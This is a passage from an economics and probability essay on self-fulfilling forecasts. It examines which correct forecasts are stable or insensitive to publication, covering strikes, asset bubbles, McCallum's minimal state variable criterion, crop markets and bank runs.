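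A second example has a parameter that can vary. Suppose a strike happens only if the workers prepare for it and the employer fails to head it off. A higher published probability makes the workers likelier to prepare, but it also makes the employer likelier to settle. A simple formula for this is

f(p) = rp(1 − p),

where r lies between 0 and 4. A forecast of zero is always correct, since nobody then prepares, and its slope is r. If r is greater than 1, there is also a non-zero correct forecast, p* = 1 − 1/r. The derivative is f′(p) = r(1 − 2p), which at p* comes to 2 − r. It is zero only at r = 2, where the correct forecast is 50% and sits exactly at the peak of the curve.

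The non-zero fixed point is insensitive within 0.1 if r is between 1.9 and 2.1, iteration-stable if r is between 1 and 3, and learning-stable for every r above 1. At r = 3.2, the correct forecast is about 69% and the slope there is −1.2. Repeated forecasting eventually alternates between 51% and 80%, while gradual adjustment with small enough steps converges to 69%.

This family has an exact solution because r is a second unknown. As r rises from 1 to 4, the slope at p* falls from 1 to −2, so it must pass through zero. If the balance of power between workers and employers shifted slowly, the correct forecast would be exactly insensitive only for an instant.

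### Existence under the other criteria

Learning-stable fixed points are much easier to find. Suppose that f(0) > 0 and f(1) < 1, so neither extreme forecast is correct. The gap f(p) − p is then positive at p = 0 and first reaches zero at the lowest fixed point, so it can't be rising there. Its slope is f′(p) − 1, so f′(p) is at most 1 at that point. Equality would require another coincidence, with f(p) = p and f′(p) = 1 holding at the same p, so the lowest fixed point is typically learning-stable. The same argument, starting from p = 1, applies to the highest fixed point.

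*The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) describes a theory of which this is the simplest case. A fixed point has index +1 if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 if it crosses from below to above. If no crossing has a slope of exactly 1, the indices add up to +1. The bank's correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% have indices +1, −1 and +1. A fixed point with slope zero always has index +1, but the theory does not determine how flat the curve is at a +1 crossing. Small changes in the curve also leave the total unchanged, but they generally make a slope of exactly zero nonzero.

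McLennan argues that economists should expect to observe only equilibria with index +1. His argument combines a theorem with a hypothesis about behaviour. The theorem, which holds for games and for markets, is that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 if it is stable under some natural process of adjustment. The hypothesis is that equilibria without such stability do not persist, and he finds strong support for it in experiments. He also warns that the principle has exceptions. In the bank example, it would rule out the 60% forecast but leave the choice between 10% and 90% open.

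With several forecasts, the index is the sign of the determinant of the identity matrix minus the matrix of slopes, and an index of +1 no longer guarantees stability. Suppose two published forecasts each affect their own outcome with a slope of 2 and have no effect on the other's. The determinant is (1 − 2)(1 − 2) = 1, so the index is +1, yet gradual adjustment moves both forecasts away from the fixed point. Gradually adjusted forecasts can even circle the only correct forecast forever.

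Iteration-stable fixed points can be missing even with a single forecast. Take the falling curve

f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(10(p − 0.5))).

Because the curve falls, it crosses the diagonal only once, at 50%, where its slope is −2.5. Its only correct forecast therefore passes the learning test but fails the tests of repeated forecasting and insensitivity, as the navigation service's forecast of a jam does. The curve is nearly level at its two ends, but they are far from the diagonal. Near a forecast of 0.7%, for example, the slope is only −0.07, but the event is almost certain to happen.

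### How often a fixed point is nearly level

A tolerance of ε allows a range of slopes instead of only a slope of exactly zero, so a fixed point can qualify without a perfect coincidence. How often this happens depends on which response functions are likely. If a forecaster does not know the response function and treats it as drawn at random from some family, the Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of fixed points where the function is nearly level. Berzin, Latour and León (2022), in *Kac-Rice formula*, trace the formula to the 1940s, when Mark Kac wanted to count the real roots of random polynomials and Stephen Rice was studying random signals in communications.

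The formula adds up, over all forecasts p, how likely the curve is to be at the diagonal there, and weights each crossing by |f′(p) − 1|, the rate at which the gap between the curve and the diagonal is changing. Without this weight, the formula would measure how much of the curve lies in a narrow band around the diagonal. A curve that crosses at a sharp angle passes through the band quickly, so such crossings would count too little.

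Marinucci (2021), in *Some Recent Developments on the Geometry of Random Spherical Eigenfunctions*, gives a version that counts only the crossings at which a second quantity lies in a chosen set. For insensitivity, the second quantity is the slope and the set is the range from −ε to ε. Let φₚ(y, s) be the joint probability density of the outcome f(p) = y and the slope f′(p) = s. The expected number of fixed points with a slope in that range is

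N(ε) = ∫₀¹ ∫₋ε^ε |s − 1| φₚ(p, s) ds dp.

If the density is never greater than C and ε is at most 1, then N(ε) ≤ C ∫₋ε^ε (1 − s) ds = 2Cε. The probability that a curve has at least one such fixed point is at most the expected number, so it is also at most 2Cε. This bound follows from the general formula, but Marinucci's own subject is random waves on a sphere.

An invented family of zigzag curves makes it possible to check the bound by hand. Each curve starts at a random height between 0 and 1, heads up or down with equal probability, and turns back whenever it reaches 0 or 1. It is equally steep throughout, and the steepness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. At any given forecast, the outcome is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the slope, independently, anywhere between −2 and 2. The joint density is 1/4 everywhere, which makes C = 0.25. (The corners don't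 matter, because the chance that one lies exactly on the diagonal is zero.)

| Kind of fixed point | Expected number per curve |
|---|---|
| Any | 1.25 |
| Learning-stable (slope below 1) | 1.125 |
| Iteration-stable (slope between −1 and 1) | 0.5 |
| Insensitive within 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Exactly insensitive | 0 |

The 0.05 equals the bound 2Cε. It can also be confirmed directly, because a zigzag has a fixed point that is insensitive within 0.1 only if its steepness is 0.1 or less, which is true of one curve in twenty. The table also agrees with McLennan's rule, since the curves average 1.125 fixed points with index +1 and 0.125 with index −1, a difference of exactly 1.

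These numbers depend heavily on C, which is large when the forecaster already knows a lot about the curve. If good evidence shows that readers hardly react, so that the slope must lie between −0.05 and 0.05 and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, C is at least 10. The bound for a tolerance of 0.1 is then 2 or more, which rules nothing out, and in fact every fixed point is insensitive. So nearly level fixed points are rare when responses vary widely in strength, but normal when responses are weak.

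For the exact version, Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their paper's appendix that if a random response function is smooth enough, and its outcome and slope have a bounded joint density, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 has a slope of zero. (They use this to prove that score-maximising forecasts are almost never fixed points.) One of their examples is a Gaussian process, a random curve whose heights at any set of forecasts jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Some of these curves go below 0 or above 1, so they can't represent probabilities. Discarding those curves raises the bound on the density but keeps it finite, as long as a positive share of curves remains.

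#### More than two possible outcomes

A forecast of the winner of an election with n candidates has n − 1 free probabilities, since the last one follows from the rest. Each of the n − 1 outcome probabilities may respond to each of the n − 1 published ones, so full insensitivity requires every slope in an (n − 1) × (n − 1) matrix to be zero. With three candidates, a correct and fully insensitive forecast must satisfy six equations in two unknowns, two for correctness and four for the slopes. With ten candidates, it must satisfy 90 equations in nine unknowns.

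A tolerance helps less with more than two outcomes than it does with two. The Kac–Rice formula can also count only the points where a whole matrix meets some condition. For example, *Local repulsion of planar Gaussian critical points* (2022) uses it to count the peaks, troughs and saddles of a random surface separately, according to the surface's matrix of second derivatives. If every slope has to lie within ε of zero, the expected number of insensitive fixed points with n outcomes is roughly proportional to (2ε)^((n − 1)²). At ε = 0.1, this factor is 0.2 for two outcomes, 0.0016 for three and about 0.0000005 for four. These factors are not probabilities, because each is multiplied by a constant that depends on the family of curves.

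Oesterheld and colleagues' result shows that, with probability one, the matrix at a fixed point is nonsingular as well as nonzero. A small change in the forecast in any direction therefore changes the outcome probabilities to first order. For example, if a forecaster moves one point of probability from the first candidate to the second, the real probabilities shift at least slightly in a typical smooth case.

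### Responses that are flat for a reason

All of this assumes that nothing about the situation favours a slope of zero. That assumption fails for the comet from the first section, because no forecast affects its return, so the correct forecast is exactly insensitive. It also fails for a published forecast that nobody reads. If there is a 30% chance that a forecast will have no readers, 30% of the possible curves are flat. The joint density is then unbounded at slope zero, so neither the bound 2Cε nor Oesterheld and colleagues' result applies.

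A curve can also be level because the outcome has reached a limit. For example, a concert hall might have 2,000 seats, and any published attendance forecast above 1,500 might attract enough people to fill it, because people like to go to popular concerts. A forecast of 2,000 is then correct, and a forecast of 1,900 would have led to the same attendance. The curve is level for all forecasts above 1,500, so only one of the two equations is left to solve. Depositors' response to warnings about a bank can level off in the same way.

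Finding an exactly level response at a correct forecast would be good evidence of some such cause, because one is so unlikely to arise by chance. A nearly level response is weaker evidence, because one in twenty of the zigzags has one by chance.

#### Steps

Decisions with a cut-off produce curves made of level steps. Any fixed point on such a curve is exactly insensitive unless it lies at a jump, but there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 epidemic. A forecaster publishes the probability that there will be many cases. If it is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise the government does nothing and there are many. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, but no forecast is correct,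 because every forecast up to 50% makes many cases certain and every higher forecast makes them impossible.

Suppose the risk of many cases is a without distancing and b with it, where b is lower than a, and the government acts when the forecast is above t. A forecast of a is correct if a is no higher than t, because the government then does nothing. A forecast of b is correct if b is above t, because the government then acts. If t is at least b but below a, neither forecast is correct. A sensible government would put its cut-off in that range. For example, if distancing lowers the risk from 40% to 10%, and the government can tolerate a 10% risk but not a 40% risk, it might act at forecasts above 30%, and then no correct forecast exists.

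If a, b and t were instead three independent draws from the same continuous distribution, with the larger of the two risks labelled a, t would fall between the risks with probability 1/3. Otherwise, a correct forecast would exist and small changes in it would have no effect on the outcome, unlike at any fixed point of a typical smooth curve.

Only downward jumps cause this problem. If warnings make an event more likely, the curve may jump upwards, but an upward jump can cross the diagonal only from below to above. Since the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A rising response function therefore always has a fixed point, however many jumps it has.

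Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster would also be right on average about the epidemic. But it would toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 50% and 51%, where the outcome is as sensitive as possible to the forecast, since that one-point difference decides whether the epidemic spreads.

#### Forecasts with conditions attached

Boeken and colleagues propose publishing two numbers instead, the risk if the government imposes distancing and the risk if it does not. In their example, the correct numbers are 0% and 100%. The government chooses distancing because its risk is lower, and few cases follow, as forecast. The published numbers still influence which policy the government chooses, but not how risky each policy is. Each conditional risk therefore has a slope of zero at every forecast, like the comet.

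Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's choice, and no hidden factor affects both the choice and the outcome. If either condition fails, the same causal links allow some response for which no correct conditional forecast exists. The first condition fails if the forecast frightens citizens into staying at home before the government decides. The second may fail if the government also looks at hospital admissions, which reflect how far the disease has already spread. The forecaster can handle such cases by making the forecast conditional on more factors, such as how many people stay at home, but the forecast then contains more numbers and is harder to use.

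A conditional forecast can also be exactly insensitive and still contain an error that outcomes never reveal. If the forecaster had published 0% with distancing and 50% without it, the government would still have chosen distancing, and few cases would have followed. Nobody would have discovered that the second number should have been 100%. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but counterfactually incorrect.

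#### Readers with different cut-offs

People who respond to a forecast rarely all have the same threshold for acting. Suppose a national forecast gives the share of cities that will have a large outbreak. A city has one unless its mayor acts, and each mayor acts if the forecast is above a personal threshold. If all the thresholds are equal, there is again no correct forecast, unless the shared threshold is 100%. If they vary smoothly across many cities, then f(p) = 1 − G(p), where G(p) is the share of mayors whose threshold is below p. This curve has no noticeable jumps, so some forecast is correct, at least to within a tiny fraction of a point.

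However, its slope is now minus the density of thresholds at the correct forecast, instead of zero. This is because a slightly higher forecast also prompts action by the mayors whose thresholds lie just above the correct forecast. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, the correct forecast is 50% and the slope is −5. If they follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution around 50% with a standard deviation of 18 points, the response is the falling curve from earlier, with its slope of −2.5. Even when the thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the slope is −1. For the slope to be within 0.1 of zero, at most one mayor in a thousand could have a threshold in each percentage point around the correct forecast.

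The slope is also smaller if the mayors' measures are less effective. If acting prevented only one outbreak in ten, the same density of thresholds would produce a slope one-tenth as large. So a forecast about a disease that nobody can do much about is close to insensitive, even if everyone reads it and responds.

Varied thresholds can also produce an exactly insensitive forecast if none of them is close to the correct forecast. Suppose half the mayors act at any forecast above 20%, and the other half only above 80%. Any forecast between these two levels leads to outbreaks in half the cities, so 50% is correct, and it would take an error of about 30 points to change the outcome. This forecast passes the exact version of the criterion, and the finite-range version over a wide range. But the 50% comes from the even split between cautious and reluctant mayors, and would be the same for any disease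 that spreads unless a mayor acts.

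## Whether insensitive forecasts match fundamentals in economic models

The word "fundamentals" has at least three meanings. The first is a value computed from background facts. If a share pays 3 guilders per period and money in the bank earns 5%, the dividends are worth 3/0.05 = 60 guilders today. The second is the no-forecast baseline, the price that would result if nobody published a forecast. Traders would then rely on their own expectations, and if they expected 70, the price would be close to 70 whatever the dividends were worth. The third is what economists call the fundamentals solution of a model, the self-consistent path that contains no bubble and no sunspot. Prices on a bubble path rise because people expect them to rise, and prices on a sunspot path follow an irrelevant signal because people expect them to follow it.

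McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, traces the bubble-free sense to Burmeister, Flood and Garber, who in 1983 defined a bubble as a component added to the part of a price that reflects market fundamentals. Such a bubble doesn't have to explode. McCallum admits that economists must identify the fundamental part separately for each model, but he says they rarely disagree about it.

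The insensitivity criterion avoids that judgement because it uses only the response function. The question is whether it leads to the same forecasts.

### A share that is mostly resale value

Someone who buys the share today will receive one dividend and can then sell. Competition between traders therefore sets the price at

p = (expected next price + 3)/1.05.

*Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models as traders, uses a market of this kind with the same dividend and interest rate. If a forecaster publishes a constant price forecast p and every trader believes it, the response function is f(p) = (p + 3)/1.05. Its only fixed point is 60, which is also the value computed from the dividend and interest rate.

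The slope is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. A forecast of 66, which is 10% above the fundamental value of 60, produces a price of 65.71, so the forecast error is less than half a percent. The multiplier from the earlier section, 1/(1 − 1/1.05), is 21. If the dividend rises permanently by 0.05 guilders, the price rises by less than 0.05 while the forecast stays at 60, but by a full guilder once the forecast adjusts fully.

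The textbook fundamental price fails the insensitivity test badly because a buyer pays mainly for the expected resale price. Of the 60 guilders, the coming dividend accounts for 2.86 and the expected resale for 57.14. The dividends do determine the value of 60, but almost entirely through what people expect others to pay.

A forecast of 60 passes the relative version of the criterion, because no other steady price comes true. But if a forecaster publishes a whole path of prices, many forecasts are correct, since any path of the form 60 + c × 1.05^t satisfies the pricing equation. With c = 1, the price starts at 61 and reaches about 71 after 50 periods and 191 after 100, and each price is exactly right given the next. Because the equation is linear, raising the forecast for any one period by a guilder raises the previous period's price by 0.952 guilders, on the steady path and on every bubble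 path. All the paths are therefore equally sensitive, and ranking them by slope doesn't favor any of them.

Measured in percentages, sensitivity differs between the price paths, but it is not lowest at the fundamental price. The units matter because the forecast is of the next period's price but affects today's. At a steady 60, a 1% higher forecast raises today's price by 0.952%. On a bubble path that has reached 120, it raises the price by 0.976%. On a path that is falling away from 60, has reached 30 and will reach zero within 15 periods, it raises the price by only 0.905%. If lower sensitivity meant a more fundamental price, the falling path would therefore count as the most fundamental of the three.

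Sensitivity also depends on the forecast horizon. Suppose traders know the dividends and the forecaster publishes a forecast of the price T periods ahead. Traders discount the forecast price T times, so the slope is 1.05^(−T), which is about 0.61 at 10 periods and falls below 0.1 at 48. Evans, Hommes and colleagues derive the same inverse relation between horizon and feedback in a standard asset-pricing model in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*. A forecast of 60 is therefore sensitive for tomorrow and insensitive for the distant future, even though the share and its dividends are the same. Bubble paths also meet the 0.1 tolerance at 48 periods.

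Economists also argue against bubbles on grounds that don't concern the slope. A share's price cannot follow a path below zero because the owner can throw the share away, and a rising path requires buyers to believe that the price can grow without limit. Even when a bubble-free price exists, people may not find it. In *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005) asked people to forecast prices in such a market, and the prices differed significantly from fundamental value.

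### Publishing a rule instead of a price

The criterion does better if the forecast is a rule. Suppose traders believe that the price's distance from 60 in each period is b times its distance in the previous period. If they form their expectations before they see today's price, they expect tomorrow's distance to be b² times yesterday's. Today's distance is that expected distance divided by 1.05, so when traders believe the coefficient is b, the actual coefficient is b²/1.05.

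Two coefficients are self-fulfilling, 0 and 1.05. With b = 0 the price returns to 60 after any disturbance, and with b = 1.05 it follows a bubble. The slope, 2b/1.05, is 0 at the first and 2 at the second. The bubble-free solution is therefore insensitive to small changes in b, although comparing paths in the same market produced a tie. The price remains just as sensitive to beliefs about its level. If traders also believe in a constant that puts the price one guilder too high, the actual price is 0.952 guilders too high.

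In many models the past matters for real reasons as well. Contracts signed last year affect this year's inflation, for example. A simple model of this kind is

y_t = βE_{t−1}y_{t+1} + δy_{t−1},

where y is the distance of inflation from its usual level and E_{t−1}y_{t+1} is what people in period t−1 expect it to be in period t+1. (Random shocks are left out, since they don't affect the argument.) It is a special case of a model that McCallum (2003) examines in *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution is E-Stable*. If people forecast with y_t = b·y_{t−1}, they expect b²y_{t−1} two periods ahead, and the actual coefficient is

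T(b) = βb² + δ.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.32, the solutions of T(b) = b are 0.4 and 1.6. Under the first, a deviation of 10 points shrinks to 4 and then to 1.6. Under the second, it grows to 16 and then to 25.6, because people expect it to grow. The slope of T is 2βb, which equals b when β = 0.5, so the slopes at the two solutions are also 0.4 and 1.6.

Ranking by slope puts 0.4 first, and 0.4 is also the only solution that people can learn by gradual adjustment. Neither solution is exactly insensitive. T has zero slope only at b = 0, where it equals δ, so a fixed point can pass the exact test only when δ = 0 and the past has no direct effect. With a tolerance of 0.1, a fixed point can pass the approximate test only if δ is between about −0.105 and 0.095. In this model, a tolerance on the slope therefore limits how much real persistence inflation can have if a forecast is to pass. It's odd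 for a test of fundamentals to reject a forecast because last year's contracts matter, since those contracts are a background fact like any other.

### The minimal state variable criterion

Both 0.4 and 1.6 are correct, and economists needed a way to choose between them long before anyone thought of ranking them by slope. One common rule, determinacy, accepts a solution if it is the only one that doesn't explode, here 0.4. McCallum proposed another in 1983, the minimal state variable criterion, which calls for the solution that uses no more variables than the model needs.

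McCallum identifies the bubble-free solution in two steps. First, he considers only solutions that are linear functions of a minimal set of variables, meaning a set from which nothing can be dropped if the solution is to work for all permitted values of the parameters. This excludes sunspots and solutions that use inflation from two periods ago, but it can't separate the two remaining solutions, because both use y_{t−1}. Second, he treats the coefficient on y_{t−1} in each solution as a formula in δ and evaluates it at δ = 0, where last period's inflation drops out of the model and can matter only because people arbitrarily expect it to. The formula that gives 0.4 goes to 0, as it should. The formula that gives 1.6 goes to 2, so it makes inflation depend on an irrelevant number. McCallum therefore calls the solution given by the first formula bubble-free for every δ.

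He keeps this classification separate from any claim about behaviour. He finds it plausible that real markets are generally free of bubbles, but treats that as a separate hypothesis to be settled with evidence. He says a bubble solution would still be a bubble even if people turned out to learn it.

McCallum objects to determinacy because it assumes that inflation is stable, which an economist may want to test. In one of his examples, people hold less money when they expect inflation, and the central bank changes money growth by μ points for each point of last period's inflation. With the coefficient on expected inflation that he plots, each period's inflation is b times the last, where 5b − 4b² = μ. If the bank cuts money growth by 12.5 points per point of inflation, the minimal solution is b = −1.25. One point of inflation is then followed by 1.25 points of deflation, then 1.56 points of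 inflation, and the swings keep growing. McCallum thinks economists should be able to use a model to show that such a policy is reckless, which they can't do if they accept only stable solutions.

The determinacy criterion can also leave more than one solution. If the bank instead raises money growth by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, b can be 0.5 or 0.75, and neither path explodes. The minimal solution has b = 0.5, and the solution with b = 0.75 is a bubble that dies away.

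McCallum's formula for how a believed b changes the actual one gives the slopes for the money economy in the table below. The last two rows come from a price-level model that Evans and Honkapohja put forward as a counterexample, with numbers chosen here to make the arithmetic easy:

p_t = d·p_{t−1} + h·E_{t−1}(p_t − p_{t+1}).

A believed coefficient b produces an actual coefficient of d + hb − hb².

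| Economy | Minimal solution (slope) | Other solution (slope) | Smaller slope in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation with β = 0.5, δ = 0.32 | 0.4 (0.4) | 1.6 (1.6) | minimal |
| Money growth, μ = 1.5 | 0.5 (0.67) | 0.75 (1.5) | minimal |
| Money growth, μ = −12.5 | −1.25 (−0.5) | 2.5 (−2) | minimal |
| Price level, h = 2, d = 0.28 | −0.2 (2.8) | 0.7 (−0.8) | other |
| Price level, h = 2, d = 0 | 0 (2) | 0.5 (0) | other |

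The last row counts most against the proposed definition. With d = 0, past prices do not appear in the model. Yet if people believe that half of any deviation will persist, half of it does, and small errors in that belief have no first-order effect on the outcome. The solution is exactly insensitive in b, but it is also a textbook case of past prices mattering only because people think they do. Adding a constant to the rule would still affect the outcome, with a slope of −1. The formula is the same as in the last section's strike example with r = 2, where it did not seem to be a problem.

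McCallum replies that this economy is implausible. The example needs h above 1. In the model of spending and money demand that Evans and Honkapohja use to motivate it, h is negative unless people's money balances have sizeable direct effects on the economy, and a positive d means that the central bank supplies more money after prices have been high. McCallum also argues more generally that h must be below 1. The equation contains h times the expected value of the price it determines, so the total effect of any disturbance is proportional to 1/(1 − h), which is 100 at h = 0.99 and −100 at h = 1.01. He argues that no well-formulated model should let a tiny change in a parameter reverse such a large effect. With this and similar restrictions, he proves that the minimal solution is always learnable in a wide class of linear models.

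The restriction is reasonable for a straight line, but it also limits slopes by ruling out outcomes that respond more than one for one to forecasts of themselves. A curved response doesn't have the problem McCallum describes. The response curve for the newspaper's bank has a slope of 1.225 at 60%, but it bends back, so no infinite jump occurs. His theorem therefore gives some support to ranking by slope in linear models, but little in models where several forecasts are correct because the response is curved.

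### Objections to choosing solutions this way

Robert Lucas complained in 1986 that the behavioural reason for adopting minimal solutions was unclear. McCallum presents his theorem as a late answer, arguing that people who estimate a forecasting rule from past data will end up with the minimal one.

It's harder to find such an answer for insensitivity. In another early proposal, John Taylor (1977) suggested choosing the solution with the least variance. McCallum objects that no individual has any reason to bring that solution about, and that the rule is ambiguous when a model has several variables, because one solution may have steadier prices and another steadier output. Both objections also apply to choosing the least sensitive solution, since no trader gains from making the price less responsive to forecasts, and with several forecasts the ranking by sensitivity depends on the units. Steep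 fixed points are hard to learn, but this only supports requiring stability under learning, which a fixed point with a slope of 0.95 also satisfies.

Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld objected in 1991 that the minimal solution isn't unique. They built an example where a nonlinear function of the single relevant variable also solves the model, without any extra variable. McCallum answers that his definition requires linear solutions, and that he would have said so in 1983 if he had realised it was necessary. This requirement makes the solution unique only by definition, and doesn't justify treating a nonlinear function of the same variable as less fundamental than a linear one.

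*Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* argues that McCallum's technique closely resembles the usual stability conditions and fails to produce a unique bounded solution whenever those conditions fail. That doesn't fit the money economy with μ = 1.5, where both solutions are bounded and McCallum's second step still chooses 0.5. The technique does resemble the stability conditions in ordinary cases, however, and McCallum (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Determinate and MSV Solutions in Linear RE Models*, examined whether determinate solutions always coincide with minimal ones.

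The likelihood of a bubble-free outcome depends on whether one counts possible coefficients or possible starting prices. When δ = 0, there are only two possible coefficients, and one is bubble-free. But there are infinitely many possible starting prices, and only one starts a bubble-free path. McCallum notes that nobody knows which count is relevant to a real market, so he considers his hypothesis still open.

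These choices affect policy advice. In the 1990s Michael Woodford and others warned that a central bank that reacts too strongly to forecast inflation might create extra equilibria. McCallum finds that the minimal solution in such a model is the same however strongly the bank reacts, as long as it raises interest rates by more than a point per point of expected inflation. If he is right about which solution occurs, there is no such danger. *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods* (Okano, 2026) describes determinacy, minimal variables and learnability as selection rules that economists add to a model, separate from its equations and from the way expectations feed back into outcomes. A low-slope rule would be another such addition, and the equations wouldn't imply it either.

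Al-Sadoon (2021), in *The Spectral Approach to Linear Rational Expectations Models*, studies a related kind of sensitivity. He shows that the solution of such a model can jump when its parameters change slightly, which invalidates the usual statistical methods for estimating them. His remedy is to penalise unreasonable solutions, such as those where variables fluctuate too much, and he proves that the penalised solution is unique and changes smoothly with the parameters. He aims for robustness to errors in the model, whereas the insensitivity criterion requires robustness to errors in the published forecast. The two are connected through the multiplier, which grows without limit as the slope approaches 1.

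#### When minimal solutions multiply

When interest rates can't go below zero, the minimal criterion may select no solution or many. *The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment* (Ascari and Mavroeidis, 2021) shows that standard models may then have no solution, because a large enough fall in demand leaves no level of output and inflation consistent with people's expectations. If the shocks are small enough for a solution to exist, there may be up to 2^k minimal solutions, where k is the number of states the shocks can produce (up to 1,024 solutions for ten states).

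In this setting insensitivity helps. The simplest version of their model has no shocks, an inflation target of 2% and a real interest rate of 1%. The nominal rate must equal the real rate plus expected inflation. The central bank sets the nominal rate at 3% when inflation is on target and moves it by 1.5 points for each point of inflation above or below target, but never below zero. Inflation can be steady at 2%, or at −1% with a nominal rate of zero, and both are minimal solutions.

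Near 2%, an extra point of expected inflation requires an interest rate one point higher, which the bank sets only if current inflation is two-thirds of a point higher, so the slope is 0.67. Inflation is much more sensitive to the forecast near −1%. A forecast of exactly −1% is consistent with any current inflation rate of 0% or less, including −1%. A forecast of −0.9% implies an interest rate of 0.1%, which the bank sets only when inflation is about 0.07%. A change of a tenth of a point in the forecast can therefore move inflation by more than a point. The 2% target is the less sensitive of the two forecasts, and most economists would call it the normal state of such an economy. But a slope of 0.67 is still too high to call the forecast insensitive. Whether the 2% forecast is insensitive depends on the bank's rule, because the slope is one divided by the strength of the bank's reaction.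 It falls to 0.1 only if the bank moves interest rates by 10 points for each point of inflation.

Ascari and colleagues prove that when no fully rational solution exists, there can still be a solution in which people use an overly simple forecasting model and can't detect its errors using that model. A forecast from such a model can be self-confirming without being fundamental in any of the three senses.

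### A crop whose price has only one explanation

In the asset market, the computed value and the bubble-free solution are both 60. They also coincide in a market for a perishable crop, but there the slope of the response function can be almost any negative number. The paper that introduced rational expectations, Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), starts from such a market, which works like Guesnerie's wheat market. If consumers buy β tonnes less for each extra unit of price, and farmers grow γ tonnes more for each extra unit of expected price, the slope is −γ/β.

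This market has no expected resale price, so a bubble cannot start. A single price balances supply and demand. It depends on tastes, costs and weather, so most economists would call it fundamental.

Its sensitivity is a separate matter. Suppose consumers again buy 12 − 2p tonnes, and compare three groups of farmers:

| Tonnes grown at expected price p | Equilibrium price | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| always 4 | 4 | 0 |
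| p | 4 | −0.5 |
| 3p − 8 | 4 | −1.5 |

The last formula applies when p is above 8/3. The equilibrium price is 4 in every row, and only the farmers' flexibility differs. The first row passes the exact version of the criterion and the last fails even the test of repeated forecasting, yet nobody would call 4 a fundamental price for inflexible farmers but not for flexible ones. The equilibrium price can also change while the slope stays the same. If consumers buy 24 − 2p tonnes and farmers grow p, the price is 8 and the slope is still −0.5.

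The slope is useful because it measures how much expectations soften the effect of news. In Muth's formulas, a one-tonne shock to the harvest moves the price by 1/β if it comes as a surprise, but only by 1/(β + γ) if farmers foresee it and adjust. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the price moves by 1/2 if the shock is a surprise and by 1/3 if it is foreseen.

A crop that can be stored is in some ways like a share, because speculators buy more of it when they expect its price to rise. Muth assumes they hold α tonnes for each unit of expected gain, so a higher forecast of next year's price raises this year's price, with a slope of α/(α + β). If α is 6 and β is 2, the slope is 0.75. A crop that failed the test without storage because its slope was negative could therefore fail with storage because its slope is positive. Muth argues that speculators with moderately good information still reduce price swings,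 because storage spreads each disturbance over several years.

#### The price without a forecast

If farmers simply expect last year's price, the no-forecast baseline can differ from the fundamental price. Suppose farmers grow p tonnes when they expect a price of p, and last year's price was 5. They harvest 5 tonnes, which sell at 3.5. If a forecast of 4 had been published, the price would have been 4, which is the fundamental price. Here the baseline depends on what last year's price happened to be, and the market reaches the fundamental price only if the forecast is published.

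Muth hypothesizes that people's expectations, including those of farmers and firms, on average match the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory predicted better than people did, someone could profit from it by speculating, starting a firm or selling forecasts. These opportunities disappear once average expectations match the theory. He concludes that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense will have no substantial effect unless the forecaster has inside information. As support, he cites findings that average expectations in an industry are as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, though individual firms differ considerably and reported expectations understate the changes that occur.

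If Muth is right, the price may respond strongly to traders' expectations, but their expectations don't respond to the published forecast. The share's slope of 0.952 applies only if every trader adopts the forecast. If a tenth of the market adopts it and everyone else goes on expecting 60, the slope is 0.095 and the forecast of 60 passes a tolerance of 0.1. Under Muth's hypothesis, nobody has a reason to change their mind, so the slope is zero and the no-forecast baseline is also 60. All three meanings of fundamentals then agree with the criterion, but they do so because traders learned nothing new from the forecast. The slope would also be zero if all traders were equally convinced of a bubble.

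### Banks that are calm or in a panic for no reason

In the examples so far, the criterion mostly fails by rejecting forecasts that economists would call fundamental. With bank runs, it accepts too many. Suppose the probability of a run depends on the published probability as follows:

f(p) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(p − 0.5))).

This S-shaped curve is low for reassuring forecasts, high for alarming ones and steep in between. It crosses the diagonal at about 0.7%, at 50% and at about 99.3%. The slope is 2.5 at the middle crossing and about 0.07 at the other two. A forecast of 10% leads to a risk of 1.8%, and by symmetry a forecast of 90% leads to a risk of 98.2%.

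Both outer forecasts pass the approximate version with a tolerance of 0.1, and both remain insensitive over a wide range, although the bank's loans and cash are the same in both cases. Near each crossing, the outcome depends on the depositors' mood, which depends on whether the forecast was reassuring or alarming.

Ranking by slope gives a tie here, but for the bank in the first section it put 10% first, with a slope of 0.4. That result depended on where the middle crossing was. Changing the 0.6 in that bank's formula to 0.4 mirrors the curve. The correct forecasts are then 10%, 40% and 90%, with slopes of 0.64, 1.225 and 0.4, so a 90% chance of a run ranks first. In this family of curves, the outer forecast farther from the middle crossing always has the smaller slope. The ranking therefore compares how much alarm it takes to start a panic with how much reassurance it takes to stop one.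 That is useful to know about a bank, but a bank whose depositors panic easily may still have good loans.

#### Strict equilibria

In 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig gave the standard explanation of how a sound bank can suffer a run. The bank lends for long periods but lets its depositors withdraw at any time. If the others leave their money in, a depositor with no immediate need for cash does best to wait and earn the return. If the others all withdraw, the bank has to sell its loans at a loss and anyone who waits may get nothing, so the depositor does best to withdraw too.

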